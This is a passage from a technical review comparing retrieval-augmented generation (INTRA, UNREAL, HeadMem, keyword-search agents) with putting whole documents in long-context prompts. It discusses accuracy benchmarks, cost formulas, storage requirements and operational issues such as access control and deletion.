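A fall of 6.05 makes the right answer about 420 times less likely, while a fall of 0.16 makes it only about 1.2 times less likely. INTRA therefore finds more of the passages the model depends on and fewer of the bridges.

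The researchers treat this as a good trade, and it is for exact-match scores. But removing the bridge passage may have little effect partly because the model can guess. If it sees only Brandt's biography, Lima is the obvious birthplace to name, whether or not Brandt directed the film. A user needs both passages to check the answer.

### Searching for other models

Hoffer and colleagues also gave the passages INTRA selected to other models. They measured how much these passages closed the gap between a model's performance with random passages and its performance with the complete evidence. For example, if a model answers 20% of questions correctly with random passages, 60% with all the evidence and 44% with INTRA's selection, INTRA has closed 60% of the gap.

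In an earlier version of the paper, where the encoder chose the first set of passages instead of BM25, INTRA closed an average of 59.4% of the gap for T5Gemma 2, 54.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, 53.8% for Qwen3.5-27B and 48.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude that a model benefits from searching for itself, because the evidence then suits its attention.

This only weakly supports that conclusion, because T5Gemma 2 was trained on these benchmarks' training questions, which could also explain why it used the passages better. A stronger test would repeat the measurement with passages selected by an ordinary embedding model. If T5Gemma 2 still closed the largest gap, sharing a model would not be the reason. The results do show that INTRA's selections remain useful to models that were not used in the search.

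### How much of the ability is intrinsic

The claim that retrieval is intrinsic suggests that the model could search well with little help. A rough measure of this is the share of HotpotQA questions for which each method found all the evidence within five passages.

| Method | All evidence found |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 32.2% |
| T5Gemma 2's encoder vectors, compared using MaxSim | 36.1% |
| INTRA without a first set of passages | 40.7% |
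| Embedding model with reranker | 48.8% |
| BGE, another embedding model | 54.8% |
| INTRA | 70.1% |

The second row is the best evidence for the claim, because the encoder's vectors do slightly better than BM25 even though the encoder wasn't trained for search. But they fall well short of BGE, and so does INTRA when it has to search without a first set of results from another method. Most of INTRA's lead over the embedding models depends on having that first set.

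The first search may also help by supplying a passage to the decoder. In the earlier version, the decoder answered from four passages that INTRA selected and one from the first set. Replacing that one with a fifth INTRA selection lowered the share of questions with complete evidence from 59.9% to 51.7%.

Other studies have tested attention with less preparation. Bertsch and colleagues let each cross-attention head in an older model, BART, search a whole document without any retrieval training. Word-overlap scores for summaries of government reports rose only from 48.7 to 49.7. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to INTRA, averaged the keys in each layer of an untrained decoder-only model and found that they ranked passages better than chance. That test probably understates the ability, since *HeadMem* showed that averaging over all heads hides a signal that a few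 of them carry. *HeadMem* is better evidence for intrinsic retrieval than INTRA because it changes no weights, although it does use labelled questions to choose the heads.

The word "intrinsic" therefore describes INTRA's stored vectors better than its search. A model trained to write text produces vectors good enough to search, but INTRA needed labelled evidence and a first search to produce good queries for them. In *Retrieval as Attention*, which predates INTRA, Jiang, Gao and colleagues had already trained a single transformer to both retrieve and read.

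### Extending the method to decoder-only models

Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that INTRA's design excludes decoder-only models. This is a serious restriction because, as they note, open encoder-decoder models are scarcer and weaker. Single-model retrieval can still work with decoder-only models. *ImpRAG* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had already divided such models into groups of layers and trained them to retrieve and generate together.

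UNREAL removes the restriction while keeping the language model frozen. The model reads each passage separately, and the software stores the residual stream from one middle layer. When a question arrives, the software reads the residual stream at the retrieval tokens, combines the layers using learned weights, and ranks the passages with MaxSim. The method trains fewer than 500,000 parameters, but it still uses labelled evidence for training and starts from BM25 results.

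Kinderman and colleagues tested UNREAL on 21 million Wikipedia passages. Their best model found all the evidence within ten passages for 73.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 49.1% for the strongest conventional system. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the figures were 60.1% and 31.7%. With the same model writing the answers, exact match on HotpotQA rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. The training questions also came from Wikipedia, so these results don't show how well the method would search a company's contracts or emails.

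Unlike INTRA, UNREAL can't answer directly from the stored vectors because it uses a decoder-only model. It has to read the selected text again.

### The cost of storing encoded passages

INTRA stores 2,560 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the pool of 100 million tokens takes 512 GB, whereas the text itself would take roughly 0.4 GB. 512 GB is still compact for a cache, since storing separate keys and values for each of the decoder's 34 layers would take 27 times as much.

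The seven-vector version used for searching adds another 27 GB, and its compression reduces accuracy. In one series of tests, INTRA found all the evidence for 71.2% of HotpotQA questions with every token's vector, 59.9% with seven vectors per passage, and 48.9% with one vector per passage, as in a basic vector database.

In return, the model can begin its answer sooner. With 100 passages, the first token took 45.5 milliseconds, compared with 518.5 when the model read the text again. With five passages, as in the accuracy tests, the first token came only 27 milliseconds sooner. INTRA generates the remaining tokens slightly more slowly, so a 128-token answer based on 20 passages took a little longer overall than with ordinary RAG. These times exclude the search.

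### What INTRA replaces

INTRA removes the separate embedding model and reranker from a RAG system, and the model doesn't have to process retrieved text again. INTRA still keeps an external store of encoded passages. For large collections, Hoffer and colleagues assume an approximate nearest-neighbour index like those in vector databases, and BM25 also needs a word index.

As with HeadMem, an operator can add or delete passages and see which ones the model used for an answer, but a new model would have to encode the whole collection again.

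Hoffer and colleagues tested INTRA only on fixed collections and questions with short answers, and they don't present it as a replacement for RAG on the open web. INTRA suits a stable collection that people search often, where the operator has room for a store more than a thousand times the size of the text.

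## Putting everything in the prompt compared with searching a store

HeadMem and INTRA both search text stored outside the model. When the documents fit in the context window, developers can instead put everything in the prompt and rely on attention alone to find the relevant parts. Neither approach was consistently better in comparisons from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy depends on the type of question, the strength of the model and the quality of the search, while cost depends mainly on how many questions people ask about the same text.

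### Different tasks favour different methods

*LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 2,326 questions about novels, financial reports and academic papers. The texts were close to either 32,000 or 128,000 tokens long. The researchers changed the names of characters in the novels so that models couldn't answer from memory. The RAG system combined BM25 with dense retrieval and gave the model five 600-token passages. The table shows the average accuracy of 11 models with the full text minus their average accuracy with RAG, in percentage points. A positive number means the models were more accurate on average with the full text.

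| Task | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | 0.1 | −5.3 |
| Reasoning from the text | 4.7 | −1.4 |
| Comparing two parts of the text | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| Recognising that the text lacks the answer | −10.4 | −22.4 |
| All tasks | 2.4 | −3.7 |

Comparison questions need at least two passages, and the search often missed one because the question described it only briefly or abstractly. The five passages also made up only about 2% of the longer texts. Qwen2.5-72B improved steadily when it received more passages, so retrieving more than five would probably have narrowed the gap.

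RAG's biggest lead came on questions the text did not answer, where models given the full text were more likely to invent an answer. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o responded correctly to 56% of these questions with the full text and 67% with RAG.

RAG's average lead at 128,000 tokens is misleading because it depends heavily on Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored 15% with the full text and 53% with RAG. Without that model, the lead shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did 7 to 10 points better with the full text, while most of the open models did better with RAG. All 11 models are now old, and since the strongest ones gained most from the full text, using the full text probably compares even better with RAG on current models.

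### Finding some of the evidence but not all of it

A search can find some of the facts a question needs but miss others, and this problem isn't limited to comparison questions. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, studied questions that require two to four facts from different articles in a collection of 609 news stories. When an embedding model ranked 6,296 passages from the collection, the top ten included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

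Simple probability explains much of this difference. Suppose a search finds each fact 60% of the time, independently of the others. For a question that needs three facts, it finds at least one with probability $1 - 0.4^3$, or 94%, but all three with probability $0.6^3$, or 22%.

The researchers then asked models 50 of these questions. With ten retrieved passages, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With whole articles in the prompt, the figures were 86%, 82% and 78%. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison, because those prompts always contained every necessary article, plus 20 chosen at random, whereas RAG had to search the whole collection. The results show that the models read well once someone has found the right articles, but not that they can do without a search. Random articles are also easy to ignore. Qiu, Embar and colleagues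 argue in *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models* that benchmarks with overly simple contexts overestimate what models can do with a whole knowledge base in the prompt.

A second test was fairer because both methods used the same 11 research papers. Each question identified a paper only by its first author's surname or a few words of its title. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on the questions that had an answer. The last column shows the scores when the software put each retrieved paragraph back under its paper's title, abstract and section heading.

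| Model | All 11 papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

With only 38 such questions, the lead of 0.05 with GPT-5 amounts to about two answers. But the full papers scored higher with all five models, and with three open models on a larger sample. The headings helped four of the five, which suggests that RAG loses some accuracy because splitting a document separates a paragraph from its author's name.

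RAG also made models refuse more of the answerable questions, 24 to 40% compared with 13 to 18% with the full papers. Refusing is the correct response when a question has no answer, so some of RAG's advantage on those questions in *LaRA* may come from searches that found little, rather than from better judgement.

The title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper is too strong in two ways. First, they tested a basic dense search, without BM25, reranking or a second query. INTRA retrieved the complete evidence on HotpotQA much more often, which suggests that developers can raise this limit considerably. Second, models can also miss evidence in the text they read. When a question came with two relevant sentences in a long text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 65% of the time and the other only 21%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both almost every time. They were also at least 98% accurate on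 an easier test that placed two facts among unrelated sentences, in texts of up to a million characters.

### Removing text that would have fit

Search can still be useful with strong models, even when the whole document fits in the prompt. In *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era*, Xu, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that removing part of the document can help slightly. Their method is called TreeFuse.

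1. A language model reads the whole document once and divides it into a tree of sections and subsections. It writes a title, a summary and a list of facts for each one, and the software links these to the original text.
2. When a question arrives, the same model reads the descriptions and rates every section's relevance from 0 to 10.
3. BM25 separately compares the question with each sentence or short paragraph. A strong match selects the whole section around it.
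4. The software keeps every section that either method selected, along with the sections above it in the tree, and puts their original text in the prompt.

Suppose a tenant asks when the lease for Unit 14 ends. The model might rate the section on termination highly, while BM25 selects a schedule at the back because one line mentions Unit 14. The summaries help choose the text, but the answering model receives the original wording.

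The researchers tested the method with Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3. On three sets of questions from LongBench, the average F1 was 1.72 points higher than with the full text, and the prompts were 58.55% shorter. The gain was 0.98 points on questions about scientific papers, and 1.72 and 2.46 points on the two multi-hop sets. On the 32,000-token part of *LaRA*, accuracy rose only from 80.17% to 80.59%, with 43.87% less text.

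A large part of the LongBench gain comes from Kimi-K2.6, which improved by 3.77 points, while the other three models improved by an average of about 1 point. Some of the documents were also very short by current standards. The scientific papers average under 5,000 tokens, according to Li and colleagues, who had criticised earlier comparisons for using these papers. The result is therefore weak evidence about texts of a million tokens.

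The 58.55% saving applies only to the prompt for the final answer. A 35-billion-parameter model must first read the entire document and then, for each question, the description of every section. This extra work can be worthwhile if people ask many questions about one document or if the answering model is much more expensive. The method doesn't help if the document is too long for the first model to read.

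Five existing methods of shortening the text all scored below the full text on average, on every LongBench task and on *LaRA*. Variants of TreeFuse often did too. With Qwen3.8-Max on the two multi-hop sets, the full text scored 79.9 and TreeFuse 81.1, but the variant that selected sections by keywords alone scored 75.0 and the one that used fixed 200-token pieces scored 76.1. Cutting a document that fits in the prompt is evidently more likely to remove something useful than a harmful distraction, unless the selection is very good.

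### Losing evidence while reasoning

Reasoning can weaken a model's ability to retrieve from its own prompt. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long list of numbered keys, each paired with a random code. One version of the task named the key to look up, and the other required the model to solve a short mathematics problem to identify it. The table shows how often models gave the right code.

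| Model | Text length | Key given | Key found by reasoning | Key and start of entry supplied after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,000–32,000 | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64,000–128,000 | 25.5% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 4,000–32,000 | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 64,000–128,000 | 37.0% | 14.9% | 17.9% |

For the last column, the researchers took cases where the model had solved the problem correctly, stopped it just before it looked up the code, and supplied the key and the beginning of the matching entry. The model only had to copy the rest, yet it still often wrote a wrong code. Most of the loss therefore came from copying, and the researchers suspect that the words written during reasoning act as distractors.

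Their remedy, RecaLLM, trains the model to stop during its reasoning and copy the evidence it needs. It writes a special marker to begin a quotation, and until it ends the quotation the software allows only tokens that continue some exact passage of the earlier text. If $c$ is that text and $r_{1:k}$ the $k$ tokens quoted so far, the permitted next tokens are

$$\mathcal{A} = \{\,v : c_{i:i+k-1} = r_{1:k}\ \text{and}\ c_{i+k} = v\ \text{for some position}\ i\,\}$$

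For example, if the model has quoted "Key 1837:" and this text appears only once in the prompt, it can only continue with the code that follows it there. The model can still quote an irrelevant passage, but it can't invent one. Training rewards the model both for answering correctly and for quoting the right evidence.

On the key-and-mathematics task, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 7.5% to 86.3% in long texts. The training included that kind of task, so RULER, a separate benchmark, is a better test. Llama-3.1-8B gained 24.2 points on RULER at 128,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.1, although the RecaLLM training used texts of at most 10,000 tokens. *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trained models to consult the text as they reason. Its version of Qwen3-8B scored 36.2 on LongBench v2, compared with 32.8 when training rewarded only the format and the final answer, and 33.0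 for the released model.

All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and random codes are harder to copy than ordinary words, so the problem may be much smaller in the strongest current models. RAG doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because accuracy also fell in the shorter texts. But a retrieved passage of a few hundred tokens gives the model far less text to search, and the system can fetch it again when needed.

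### What repeated questions cost

When people return to the same text, the cost of rereading it matters. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compares two ways for an assistant to remember earlier conversations. One sends the full history to GPT-5-mini with every question. The other uses Mem0, a memory system in which a cheaper model extracts short facts from the history and a vector database stores them. The system retrieves 20 facts for each question.

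For a history of about 101,600 tokens, the total costs in dollars after $N$ questions are roughly

$$C_{\text{full}} = 0.0265 + 0.0036\,(N-1), \qquad C_{\text{memory}} = 0.0437 + 0.0013\,N$$

The full history costs less per question after the first because OpenAI charges only 10% of the normal price for cached text. Most of the memory system's initial cost of 4.37 cents comes from extracting the facts. Its total cost falls below that of the full history at about the tenth question, and after 20 questions it is 7.0 cents, compared with 9.5 for the full history. With histories of 500,000 tokens, the memory system becomes cheaper at the ninth question.

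The memory system paid for this with much lower accuracy.

| Benchmark | Full history | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 82.4% | 49.0% |
| LoCoMo | 92.9% | 57.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 69.8% | 62.5% |

Extraction had discarded details that later questions needed. One user had attended yoga twice a week and later mentioned going three times. Mem0 kept only the first figure, so the assistant gave the outdated answer, while GPT-5-mini answered correctly from the full history.

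These results are evidence against extracting facts more than against searching. A store that keeps the original messages would not lose such details and would be cheaper to build. At the price the researchers paid for embeddings, embedding the whole history would cost about 0.2 cents. If each search returned as much text as Mem0's did, the first question would cost about 0.3 cents in total, an eighth of its cost with the full history in the prompt. The researchers did not test how accurate this approach would be.

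The ten-question crossover also depends on the cache still being available. If a user returns only every few days and the cache has expired, each question costs the full 2.65 cents, and the memory system is cheaper from the second question.

Developers can also choose a method for each question. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) found that full context scored higher overall than RAG, but both gave the same answer to most questions, including many they got wrong. Its system, Self-Route, therefore tries RAG first and supplies the whole text only when the model's output indicates that the passages don't contain the answer. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice before any search, using the question and basic information such as the document's type, length and opening lines. With written guidelines, Qwen3-235B made the best choice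 about 70% of the time, compared with about 53% without them.

If the model uses the full text for a share $p$ of questions, the average cost is

$$C = C_{\text{route}} + p\,C_{\text{full}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{RAG}}$$

Chen and colleagues estimate that reading 100,000 tokens with Qwen3-235B costs 2.8 cents. A RAG attempt costs about 0.08 cents, and a small model can choose between RAG and the full text for 0.02 cents. If 30% of questions need the full text, the average cost is about 0.9 cents per question, about a third of the cost of always reading the full text.

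### Agents that search by keyword

Some developers have dropped the vector database without putting everything in the prompt. They use agents, which are language models that repeatedly run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent can search files with grep, a command that lists every line containing a word or pattern. If the first search finds nothing useful, the agent tries another word or opens a promising file.

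Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that early versions used RAG with a local vector database, but that the team soon found that "agentic search generally works better" (statement reproduced on plan-stack, a website about coding tools). In *why i stopped using rag for coding agents and you should too* (jxnl.co, 2025), a developer at Cline, another coding agent, described becoming "the number one advocate against using RAG" there.

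Cursor, a competing coding tool, made the opposite choice and indexes code for semantic search. Kuba Rogut described both decisions in a 2026 conference talk published by AI Engineer. Rogut has a commercial interest in the question, because he works for turbopuffer, which supplies Cursor's search database. He reported that semantic search clearly helped with questions about codebases, but had smaller effects in an online test on ordinary requests, many of which don't need it.

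Keyword search works well for code because a function has the same name wherever a program uses it. In *Better Call Grep* (2026), keyword search was more accurate than vector search at completing code that refers to functions and variables defined elsewhere. But each method solved some cases the other missed.

The best controlled comparison used conversations instead of code. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 116 LongMemEval questions about long chat histories, using either grep or a vector index with a reranker to search. They used four harnesses, the programs that run a model and its tools. When search results went straight into the prompt, agents answered more questions correctly with grep in every combination of model and harness tested. The smallest lead was 76.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two questions, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude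 Code. The largest was 86.2% to 62.9%, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Chronos, the researchers' own harness.

Grep's advantage disappeared when the software wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open. Vector search was then more accurate in five of ten combinations. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, grep's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, while vector search fell from 75.9% to 67.2%. The choice of harness could matter as much. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code.

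Chronos also gave the agent 15 vector search results before it began, even in the runs that otherwise used only grep, so its scores aren't evidence that grep is enough by itself. The other three harnesses don't have this problem. But all the agents searched small collections, and the researchers had added a list of dated events to each history, which makes questions about time easier to answer by keyword.

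*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) points out that these results come from conversations and may not apply to code. It cites another comparison in which agents that explored a codebase found the relevant lines better than conventional search did.

Keyword agents did somewhat worse than RAG on ordinary documents. In *Keyword search is all you need*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026) compared a keyword agent with a basic RAG system from Amazon, their employer. Both used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On five collections, the agent's answers averaged 91% of RAG's score for correctness. The agent nearly equalled RAG on technical papers about a blockchain and language models, but reached only 80% of its score on Paul Graham's essays, where a question is less likely to use the author's words. On complex financial filings, the agent did better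 than RAG. The RAG system retrieved only five passages of 300 tokens and did not use BM25 or a reranker, so a stronger one might have done better than the agent there too.

These agents replace the vector index, but they still depend on an external store. The documents remain in files outside the model, a program searches them, and the results go into the prompt. This is still retrieval-augmented generation, with the model choosing the queries. Searching the files directly strengthens some of a store's advantages, because a changed file is searchable immediately, with no index to rebuild. Subramanian and colleagues recommend this approach for collections that change often.

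### Storing 3 billion tokens

Suppose an organisation has 3 billion tokens of documents, about 30 times as many as INTRA's test collection. They would fill 3,000 context windows of a million tokens each, and a window of 10 million tokens would hold a third of one percent of them. At the price Chen and colleagues give for Qwen3-235B, reading all the documents would cost about $840 per question, or $84 with a 90% discount for cached text.

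Keeping the text in a form that the model has already processed would avoid reading it again, but would take a lot of space. The full KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B, at 131,072 bytes per token, comes to

$$131{,}072 \times 3 \times 10^9 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 393 TB. The same sum gives the other figures in the table.

| What the operator stores | Bytes per token | Total for 3 billion tokens |
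|---|---|---|
| Plain text | about 4 | 12 GB |
| One vector per passage | 4 to 17 | 12 to 51 GB |
| HeadMem keys, two heads | 32 | 96 GB |
| HeadMem keys, 16 heads | 448 | 1.3 TB |
| INTRA's encoded passages | 5,120 | 15.4 TB |
| Full KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 393 TB |

The lower figure for one vector per passage assumes 1,024 two-byte numbers for every 512 tokens. The higher figure uses Subramanian and colleagues' settings of 1,024 numbers for each 300-token passage with a 20% overlap, and assumes four bytes per number. INTRA's total assumes two bytes per number. Rounding each number to one byte would reduce that total to 7.7 TB, but this would be useful only if the model could still answer accurately from the rounded vectors.

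Disks can hold any of these, but attention needs the KV cache in fast memory, and the full cache would fill the memory of about 4,900 processors with 80 GB each. The totals for HeadMem are extrapolations, since its researchers timed searches only up to a million tokens. Unlike an approximate vector index, HeadMem compares each question with every token, so even its two-head version would take almost three minutes to search 3 billion tokens at the measured speed.

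Keyword search also slows down if it reads every file. A computer that reads 2 GB per second would need six seconds to scan the 12 GB of text once, and an agent may search many times before it answers. A word index like the one BM25 uses avoids the scan.

### Needs that better reading does not remove

Long prompts would be easier to use if models read them better, but someone would still have to chowhat goes into them and keep the documents up to date. An operator can replace one passage in a store, whereas changing or deleting text in a cached prompt forces the server to recompute everything after it. If a prompt contains both an old refund policy and a new one, the model also has to work out which applies.

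Access rights are harder to enforce in a prompt than in a searched store. Suppose the collection includes salary records that only the personnel department may see. A search program can check who is asking and leave those records out, so the model never receives them. If the records are already in the prompt, an instruction to keep them secret is a much weaker safeguard, because the model can still attend to them. The company could prepare a different prompt for each group of employees, but it would need a separate cache for each prompt and a record of who may read what.

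An operator can delete one passage from a vector database, HeadMem or INTRA without affecting the rest. Deletion takes more care in systems that rewrite their sources. Mem0's extracted facts and TreeFuse's summaries can preserve information from a document after the original is gone, so the operator has to find those copies too.

Neither method has as clear an advantage in provenance, which means tracing an answer to its source. A model with the full text can cite line numbers, and asking it to do so may make its answers more accurate. In Banerjee and colleagues' harder tests, with texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, requiring citations raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points, but the citations were often incomplete. A RAG system records which passages the model received, but not which ones it used. With either method, a reader can check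 a citation only if someone has kept the original document.

A prompt also lasts only as long as the request or conversation. An assistant that sends a user's whole history with every question must keep that history somewhere between visits. So the full-context system in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's study still needs external storage for the conversations, even though it never searches them.
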